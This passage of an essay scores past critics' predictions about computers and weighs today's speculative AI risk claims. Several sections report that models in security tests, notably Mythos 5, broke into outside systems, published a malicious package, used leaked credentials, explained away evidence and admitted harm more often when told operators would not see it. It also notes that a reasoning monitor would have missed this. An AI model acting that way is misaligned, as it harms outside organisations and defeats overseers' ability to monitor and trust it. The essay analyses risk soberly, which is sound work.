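One case is too few to judge arguments from culture, and it may also be too early to judge them. Weizenbaum drew a comparison with the microscope, and about two centuries passed between the first sightings of bacteria and general acceptance of germ theory.

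The Dreyfus brothers' warning about skill fits none of the four kinds, because they derived it from a theory of how people learn. The warning held up much better than Hubert Dreyfus's predictions about computers, although both came from the same philosophy.

### Earlier attempts to score predictions

Other researchers have scored larger sets of predictions about technology. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) developed a method for turning vague statements into testable ones. They first asked what supported a prediction, such as a causal model, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or somebody's judgement. Then they extracted a statement that could turn out false and looked for unstated assumptions.

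Armstrong and colleagues' five case studies included Dreyfus's 1965 paper and the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The conference's four organisers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, thought ten people could make a "significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Armstrong and colleagues found that Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, had predicted better than the organisers, though they concluded that anyone judging fairly at the time should have trusted the organisers more. They wrote that Dreyfus was often "right for the right reasons" but pushed his claims to extremes.

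This conclusion dates from 2014, before chatbots could hold a conversation, and a prediction's score can change a good deal depending on when someone judges it. Dreyfus's extreme claims look worse now, and the Dartmouth organisers' goals look more sensible, though a summer was still far too short to achieve them.

Expertise did not help people predict dates either. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years. More than a third of the predictions put the event 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. To explain why expertise didn't help, Armstrong and colleagues cite the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts judge well when a problem repeats and they soon learn whether they were right. Weizenbaum could see within minutes how a person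 reacted to ELIZA, but nobody can get such quick feedback on a claim about every computer that people will ever build.

Muehlhauser (2016), writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, traced famous forecasts to their original sources and asked whether he would have believed them at the time. He found that later writers had exaggerated the early hype. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual jobs and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42 per cent thought machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away.

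Muehlhauser also judged Dreyfus's 1965 paper largely correct "for roughly the right reasons", though he admitted he was reading it with hindsight. He also identified a less familiar sceptic, Claude Shannon, who had helped to organise the Dartmouth conference. In 1961 Shannon said that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple job. This describes neural networks fairly well, though today's networks run on digital chips. Both Shannon, an insider, and Dreyfus, an outsider, saw that the methods of the 1960s were inadequate, but Shannon's view has aged better because he expected that other methods might work.

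The largest of these efforts was in 2022, when the consultancy Arb Research scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned the work and chose these three because they were famous for their stories rather than for being right. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions and marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated how far each prediction departed from what people already expected. The table covers predictions for at least thirty years ahead and leaves out the ambiguous ones. The column on economic and cultural effects is the total minus the predictions about technology.

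| Share correct | All predictions | What technology could do | Its economic and cultural effects | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Clarke | 47% | 51% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 32% | 41% | 19% | 6% |

Karnofsky had been arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are not hopeless. He reasonably calls the overall record mediocre. He thinks Asimov did best, because about half of Asimov's least obvious predictions came true.

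The percentages depend heavily on how a scorer treats vague wording. If Arb had counted Asimov's 14 ambiguous predictions as wrong, Asimov's score would have fallen from 44 to 35 per cent. Heinlein predicted in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as wrong, although the first satellite went up eight years later, because Heinlein was writing about ordinary passengers visiting relatives on the Moon. For *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model found ten of the 14 predictions Arb had identified there and gave seven of them the same score as Arb.

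The inventor Ray Kurzweil is an extreme example. Supporters credit him with 86 per cent accuracy. When Armstrong and colleagues asked nine volunteers to check his 1999 predictions for 2009, 42 per cent of their assessments were "true" or "weakly true". In *Futurist predictions*, Luu checked a list that an admirer had cited as evidence for the 86 per cent figure and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7 per cent. The volunteers and Luu used different lists, but that can't explain the gap between 86 and 7 per cent.

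Luu checked futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had done badly, while some, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score. The futurists tended to apply one big idea to every subject. The people he found more accurate knew a field deeply and had learned from earlier mistakes. However, he picked these people from memory after everyone on the original list had failed, which he acknowledges could bias the comparison.

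### Claims about people and claims about machines

The critics seem to have understood people better than machines. Of their six claims about what individuals would do or believe, five came true at least in part. The exception was the claim that people would see themselves as machines. Both of their claims about what machines could not do turned out to be wrong.

Arb's much larger sample points the other way. For all three writers together:

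- Predictions about what technology could do: 110 correct out of 216, or 51 per cent.
- Predictions about its economic and cultural effects: 61 correct out of 173, or 35 per cent.

Shanteau's research also suggests that experts judge things better than they judge behaviour. In 1968, for example, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool correctly predicted that by 2018 computers would let a researcher combine different organisations' records about the same people. He also asked whether the researcher would have the legal right to do so, but declined to answer, according to The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018).

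The critics' predictions about people may have held up better than those about machines mainly because they asserted less. Most of their claims about people were like "People will become attached to programs", which comes true once a fair number of people do. With more than a billion users, even rare behaviour involves many people. Their claims about machines were mostly like "No computer can translate a language", which a single counterexample disproves.

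We can check this against the claims that break the pattern. Weizenbaum was wrong when he made sweeping claims about people and organisations, such as that nobody would be responsible or that nobody could abandon a large system. Simon's prediction that a computer would become chess champion came true, but thirty years late. Dreyfus and Shannon were right in their more limited doubts about the methods of the 1960s. Modest claims have usually done better than sweeping ones, whatever their subject. But it is easy to find a rule that fits ten cases after seeing how they turned out, so someone should test this one on other predictions.

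### Warnings that failed or faded

The ten claims come from critics whom people still read, but many others were warning about technology at the same time. In 1970 Lewis Mumford, a historian who corresponded with Weizenbaum, published *The Pentagon of Power*, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked on "a flourishing market for predictions of doom". *The Triple Revolution* grew out of fears about automation in the same period. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) asks why so many "clear-eyed, serious people" were so wrong about automation, though it also argues that they were partly right.

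In 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube attacked artificial intelligence, four years before Dreyfus did. Muehlhauser read the first four chapters of Taube's book and stopped because he found them so unconvincing. Taube argued that translation needs intuition, which computers can't have. He relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser objects that if the human brain can be intelligent without violating the theorem, a machine might be able to as well. Taube was wrong about translation, and his reason was bad. He is a third example of a failed argument that computers are limited in principle, so the evidence that such arguments predict poorly depends a little less on Dreyfus.

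**The "micro-junkies", about 1984.** When home computers became popular, the press warned that they were turning husbands into addicts. In *Danger*, Firbank reported on an American survey of 6,000 couples who had both a home computer and marriage difficulties. Half of them said the computer had caused their divorce. Because the survey included only troubled couples, it could not show that computers cause trouble. Firbank also quoted a marriage counsellor who thought the real causes lay deeper, and cited Weizenbaum's view that a need for control drives compulsive programmers.

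Firbank interviewed Margaret Shotton, who was just starting to study such people and later tested the warning. Shotton recruited 106 people who considered themselves dependent on computers, meaning that they used them compulsively. She compared them with other computer owners and with people who had no computer, and interviewed some of their partners. According to Cassell, Washbrook and Eliasz (1990), in *Book reviews*, she concluded that heavy use did not turn sociable people into recluses, and that those who became dependent would have been isolated anyway. Most of the dependent users thought computing had done them good, but their partners generally disagreed, especially about its effect on relationships.

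Compulsive use existed, but Shotton believed that it affected only a small share of users and that the press had reversed cause and effect. The journalists had generalised from what they saw people doing with real machines. Such arguments can fail when the people observed are unusual or were already different before they bought the machine.

The warning has since regained some support. In *Recent innovations in video game addiction research and theory*, King, Delfabbro and Griffiths describe dramatic growth in research on technology addiction after Shotton's study. In 2019, the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases. Computers in 1984 offered far less to keep people playing than online games do now, so Shotton's findings may have been right for her time without settling whether people can become addicted to later machines.

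In 1995, Kirkpatrick Sale, a writer known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer, predicted that civilisation would collapse within 25 years. In an extract from a *Wired* interview preserved by Elon University, he argued that computers helped large economic forces destroy nature faster. His interviewer, Kevin Kelly, bet him $1,000 that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to three disasters at once: a global currency collapse, significant warfare between rich and poor, and environmental disasters of some size.

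Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, published the ruling by William Patrick, the book editor who judged Kelly's bet with Sale. Patrick gave the environmental question to Sale and the economic one to Kelly, and called the third a toss-up with an edge to Sale. He awarded Kelly the bet because its wording required all three disasters to happen together. Sale might have won if the two men had agreed that two out of three would be enough. Kelly later called "close" a poor word to use in a bet.

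Sale's warning failed because the collapse he described did not happen. He said the dollar and the yen would be worthless, but in 2020 people were using both as usual. Patrick also thought that older industrial technology had contributed far more than computers to the environmental damage, which counts against Sale's reason for predicting a collapse. But because Sale gave a date and named specific events, his error is much easier to establish than Toffler's would be.

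### How memory inflates a hit rate

Suppose that critics in the 1970s issued 100 warnings of the form "people will do this" and 100 of the form "machines cannot do that", and that 30 of each came true. All the numbers in this example are invented. Fifty years later, writers remember half of the warnings that came true. They also remember half of the failed warnings about machines, because a computer doing what critics called impossible makes a good story, but only a tenth of the failed warnings about people, which just seem dated.

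| Invented example | Came true | Failed | Remembered successes | Remembered failures | Real hit rate | Hit rate among those remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People will" | 30 | 70 | 15 | 7 | 30% | 68% |
| "Machines cannot" | 30 | 70 | 15 | 35 | 30% | 30% |

Across all the warnings, claims about people and claims about machines did equally well. Someone who studied only the remembered warnings would think that critics were right about people more than two thirds of the time, and more than twice as often as they were about machines.

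It is hard to know whether people remember critics' successes better than their failures. People still tell the story of Dreyfus losing to a chess program, and even attribute to him a failed prediction he never made. Taube also made claims about what machines could not do that proved wrong, but hardly anyone remembers him. Weizenbaum, Wiener, Dreyfus and Turkle are all well known, so their successes are probably a poor guide to how often critics in general were right. Selective memory could make the differences between kinds of argument look larger or smaller than they were.

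It would help to choose whom to score before looking at the results, as Karnofsky tried to do. Even his choice may have been somewhat biased, because readers could have lost interest in science fiction writers whose imagined futures soon looked silly. A better test of the critics would start with every article about the effects of computers in a few magazines from, say, 1976. One group would extract the predictions and remove the authors' names, and another would score them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend hiding the author's name when judging outsiders, because a reputation in one field can make someone's views on another seem more reliable than they are.

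### Right for the wrong reason

None of the ten claims came true entirely for the reason its author gave. A wrong reason makes it riskier to rely on the critic's reasoning about other things, and can suggest the wrong remedy. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that a program loses its magic once someone explains how it works. If attachment to chatbots depended on that magic, schools could weaken it by teaching how chatbots work. But the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o already knew it was software, so such lessons would probably make little difference to them.

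The Dartmouth organisers also had the right goal but a doubtful reason for thinking it achievable. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Machines now use language, but they learned it from examples, without anyone writing such a description. A funder who took the machines' eventual success as support for the organisers' reasoning might have paid for hand-written rules for decades, as Cyc's backers did.

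Dreyfus made the opposite mistake. His prediction about computers was wrong, but he explained well why hand-written rules would not be enough. His failed prediction was more useful than the organisers' successful one in that respect, because the same funder could have ignored his conclusion, accepted his explanation and looked for a method that did not need the rules.

A warning's outcome and the reason given for it should be scored separately. The score for the reason is easier to manipulate, because critics often give several reasons and an admirer can later pick whichever one turned out to be right. Weizenbaum, for example, argued that people deferred to computers because the systems were large, because nobody understood them, and because people imagined computers had powers they lacked. A scorer should decide which of these reasons his argument depended on before looking at the evidence.

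## What the record suggests about weighing speculative AI risk claims

The most serious warnings about AI today are speculative. They predict harms of a kind nobody has yet seen, and they rest mainly on argument. Some researchers expect people to lose control of AI systems, and others expect people to lose influence over their own economies and governments. Norbert Wiener gave the closest early warning in 1960, when he wrote that a machine might pursue the purpose people had stated rather than the one they meant.

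### Wiener on misstated purposes

Wiener imagined a bottle factory whose owner had programmed it for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt him with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener was more worried about nuclear war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so programmers would have to use a war game. If the game's rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, he thought the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country. He compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

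Much of Wiener's warning is advice to check that a machine's purpose is the one "which we really desire" and not "a colorful imitation of it". But he also forecast bad results whenever people told a machine only part of what they wanted. He would be wrong if machines usually did what people had in mind anyway.

By that standard he was wrong about most everyday use of chatbots, since someone who asks for a message to a sick aunt doesn't have to add that it should be kind. But he was right about some programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a score. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, mentions one that was learning to play a boat-racing game. It scored points for hitting targets, so it circled one area hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

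More serious cases came to light in September 2026, when Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. Each model had to find hidden text on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

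Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed between its two reports. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three incidents mostly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were reckless and had explained away evidence. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by clear recognition of such evidence.

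Wiener described the outcome well, since the models pursued the task as stated and ignored what any tester would have wanted. Incidents this severe seem rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as bad, though it was judging its own products. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

His explanation fits less well. The instructions were incomplete, as he would have expected, because they did not specify which systems were off limits. But when researchers replayed parts of the incident with a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, this did not reliably help. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more steps since then. Speed was not the main problem either. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which left time to intervene, but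 one took place in January and Anthropic did not find it until August.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society without any machine rebelling. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
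2. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, organisations that keep people in charge lose out to those that don't.
3. Institutions then have less reason to look after people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less need of its citizens' consent.
4. Each loss makes the others harder to prevent, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend the money on influencing laws and opinion.
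5. People eventually cannot command resources or affect decisions, and some may be unable to meet their basic needs.

This is an argument from institutions, and such arguments have a mixed record. Its economic part closely resembles *The Triple Revolution*, a 1964 memorandum which warned that computers would break the link between jobs and incomes. That did not happen for decades because people moved into work that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, while AI could also take the jobs people would otherwise move into. They may be right, but it has not happened yet. They note that workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. A large, lasting fall in that share would be good evidence for the second step of their argument.

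The argument also resembles Weizenbaum's claims of 1972 that nobody could abandon a large computer system or answer for its decisions. He gave too little weight to the courts and managers who pushed back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. In their scenario, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict and organised resistance, possibly well before the most capable systems arrive, because people act on what they expect, just as depositors who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail.

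Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect the pressures to overcome it. The comparison with Weizenbaum is therefore most useful for the early stages, when people would still have votes, wages and unions to resist with, and much less useful for the later ones. Australian courts could stop Robodebt because judges still had authority over the government, but in the later stages of the scenario people would have lost that kind of power.

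The claim that people will gradually lose control to AI would also be hard to score. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that such a loss has no single agent or defining event. Anyone who wants to test the claim should choose measures now, such as the share of income paid as wages, before knowing how they will change.

### Losing control to systems with the wrong goals

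Other warnings are about AI systems taking power. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a talk in Berkeley by the writer Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, will kill everyone. A famous thought experiment illustrates the reasoning with an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Power and resources would help it make more, so it might take what people need to survive.

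The first part of this argument, that a machine may pursue the wrong purpose, is Wiener's. The second part, that a sufficiently capable system would seek power to protect its purpose, is closer to Dreyfus's method, since he also reasoned from the nature of intelligence to conclusions about machines nobody had built. His failure is a reason to be cautious about such reasoning. But he said that computers could not do certain things, which a single program could disprove. Soares's claim is just as sweeping, while the weaker claim that AI could escape human control is much harder to disprove.

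Anthropic's incidents support the first part of the argument but offer little support for the second. The models took harmful steps to finish a task, but the company found no goals beyond the task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. Less reassuringly, when researchers interrupted replays of the Mythos 5 incident to ask about possible harm, the model admitted it 13 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. This suggests that the model's answers depended partly on who would see them, though it falls well short of a plan to deceive anyone.

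Some of these warnings include dates. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic and the industry, as saying that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". The date makes the claim easier to check than most. But Coxon said only that this "could" happen, so the claim wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't. People would also have to agree on what "out of control" means before they could check it.

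### Claims that AI will never do something

People often dismiss warnings about AI by claiming that it can't do what the warnings describe. Like Dreyfus's claims, these tend to fail because they rule out an ability when one way of achieving it seems unworkable. An excerpt from Robert Wright's *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) describes another example, the old belief that programmers would have to build the connection between words and their meanings into a machine.

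Predictions of slow AI progress have also done badly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected more progress than most, but still predicted that AI would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the typical estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions with a $1 million prize each, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of them in September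 2026.

Todd had argued publicly for fast progress, so he had an interest in this result, but the gaps are too large for that interest to explain them. A better reason for caution is that the errors were not independent. Many forecasters were unsure whether a speed-up that began in 2024 would last, and it did, so one mistake probably caused many of the bad forecasts.

Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or total economic output by now. Forecasters can therefore underestimate what AI can do without underestimating its effects on society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says that social effects are harder to predict than capabilities. It notes that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised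 when it was written.

A claim about a limit on AI can be sound if the limit comes from the task and not the machine. For example, no forecaster, human or artificial, can call a fair coin correctly much more than half the time. Narayanan and Kapoor made this kind of claim when they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting political events, particularly if the people had software to help them.

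Recent evidence challenges that prediction but has not refuted it. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters, and says that they are now close. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a contest in which ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a lead small enough to be due to chance. The lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the bots now pull well ahead, the supposed limit was in the machines.

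### Listening to critics because people ignored earlier ones

One could conclude from the early critics' record that today's critics deserve more attention than they get. The best argument for this is that people dismissed the early critics for bad reasons, even if those critics were wrong about some things. Wiener complained in 1960 that many people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers of machines because they assumed that a machine could only produce what someone had put into it. This was a poor reason to feel safe, because a program had already learned to beat its own programmer at draughts.

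Ignoring a critic can also do harm when acting on the warning would have taken little effort. Weizenbaum described people's emotional involvement with a program half a century before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o without warning. A company that took him seriously might have asked some users how they would feel about losing the model, or given everyone a few months' notice.

People also dismissed critics who were wrong. A government that believed every dismissed critic would have prepared for mass unemployment in 1964 and for the collapse of civilisation by 2020. The critics people still read were right more often than most, so believing dismissed critics looks like a better policy than it was. Many of those giving today's warnings are also not ignored outsiders. According to Parekh, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in September 2026 describing the fear that laboratories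 are racing to build self-improving systems nobody can control. When people dismiss a critic for bad reasons, there is good reason to go back and answer the argument, but its conclusion may still be wrong.

### Giving less weight to what nobody has seen

The opposite conclusion is that an unobserved catastrophe deserves less weight, because the early critics did best when they extended what people were already doing. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position for a different reason. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and further research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and better measurements soon resolved the uncertainty. A 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that have not yet happened,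 so more observation will not remove much of the uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor class a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals as a speculative risk, like the asteroid. They doubt anyone would give an over-literal system enough power to cause one, because organisations give a machine important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. In their example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

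Anthropic's incidents partly test this argument. They support it in that the company found the behaviour and added tests for it. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, while two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. But Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had not revealed behaviour this serious. One type of monitor, which checks a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because the model described everything there as simulated. Passing earlier tests is therefore weaker protection than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least when the new situation differs from the tests.

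The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can separate out a category of speculative risks and give it low priority. The history of nuclear weapons supports this objection. As Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) recounts, the physicist Ernest Rutherford thought releasing nuclear energy was impossible, and in the same year Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could do it. Szilard had no existing bomb to extrapolate from, but his argument had definite steps that physicists could test one at a time, and within a few years they had confirmed the crucial ones. Warnings about AI should likewise gain weight as their separate steps pass tests, even if nobody has seen the final harm.

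### Whether the early warnings are any guide at all

A third view is that nobody can learn much from these cases. There are only ten claims, mostly by people who taught at the same university and influenced one another. They concern harms that people can survive and often correct, such as lost skills, loneliness and unlawful debts, not permanent catastrophes. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of past warnings comes from a world in which no such catastrophe has happened, however likely one was.

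I think this view is right about how much we can learn from the cases about the probability of a catastrophe. But some current claims are still more credible than others. Mortimer Taube's argument that computers could not translate was already bad in 1961, and anyone could have seen this without waiting for a translation program. Critics' track record is only one source of evidence about a claim, and usually a weaker one than the reasoning behind the claim.

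### How far the cases should move an estimate

A likelihood ratio shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update, a person turns their starting probability into odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio.

Suppose a reader gives a claim that some AI catastrophe will happen a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 5 to 95. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose also that critics who reason as the claim's supporters do tend to understand technology slightly better if the claim is true than if it is false, so that each of their past warnings had a 60 per cent chance of proving right if it is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. Each warning that proved right then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2, and each that proved wrong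 has one of 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

Counting generously, six of the critics' ten claims came true at least in part and four mostly failed. If the ten were independent, the combined ratio would be:

1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 1.22.

The odds become 5 × 1.22 to 95, or a probability of about 6 per cent. But the cases are linked. If ten linked cases provide only as much evidence as four independent ones with the same mix of results, the ratio falls to 1.22 to the power of 0.4, or about 1.08. The table shows the results for this reader and for one who starts at 40 per cent.

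| How the ten cases count | Combined ratio | Starting at 5% | Starting at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six successes and four failures, linked | 1.08 | 5.4% | 42% |
| The same results, if independent | 1.22 | 6.0% | 45% |
| Independent, with Dreyfus's failure counted in the claim's favour | 1.83 | 8.8% | 55% |
| Ten successes, all independent | 6.19 | 25% | 80% |

The two readers disagree almost as much after the update as before it, so the early critics' record can't settle an argument between them. Selective memory should make the readers change their views even less, because people would hear mostly about the critics' successes whether or not the claim was true.

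The third row shows that it is also hard to decide how to count Dreyfus's failure. It counts against critics as forecasters, but he was wrong because computers became more capable than he expected, and that makes some dangers more plausible. Changing how this one case counts makes more difference than all ten cases make in the first row.

Direct evidence can matter far more. Suppose a test of a claim's central step gave a result four times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. That single result would raise the first reader's probability for the claim from 5 to about 17 per cent.

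### Why a low probability does not settle what to do

A person can think a disaster unlikely and still be right to pay for protection against it. Suppose that there is a 1 per cent chance this year of an AI accident costing $100 billion, and that better isolation of test systems would cut the chance by a tenth, to 0.9 per cent. The average saving is:

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

If the isolation costs $10 million, it is worth buying, even though 99 times in 100 the accident would not have happened anyway. A ban on new models that removed the whole risk would save $1 billion on average, so it would not be worth $50 billion in lost medicines and output. Only the first precaution is justified, although the probability of an accident is the same in both cases.

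Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like this for AI catastrophes. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been many, but nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model for AI catastrophes, and experts' estimates often differ tenfold or more. If the true chance of the accident were 0.001 per cent, cutting it by a tenth would save only $100,000 on average, and even the $10 million precaution would be a waste. A precaution can also make things worse. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligent system, but it concentrates power and leaves society relying on one line of defence.

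Their objection is strongest against expensive or coercive measures. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that governments need a stronger justification for restrictions that act before any harm has been shown, burden people who did not cause it, or bypass normal lawmaking. They give the example of encryption software, which the American government restricted because officials feared it would help criminals. The government eventually dropped those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

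But some measures are worth taking on almost any view of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more research on risks. These would help with harms already documented, such as chatbots strengthening delusions, and would also improve the evidence about catastrophes. Similarly, a 2 per cent chance that the asteroid would hit was enough to justify more measurements by astronomers, though it would not have justified evacuating a continent.

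For more burdensome measures, governments could decide in advance what evidence would be enough. Clear cases of models hiding their actions from their operators, or pursuing goals nobody had given them, would be reasonable triggers, and Anthropic found neither in its four incidents. Waiting for such evidence makes sense when people could undo the harm, but less so for the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people might no longer have the power to act by the time the evidence was conclusive.
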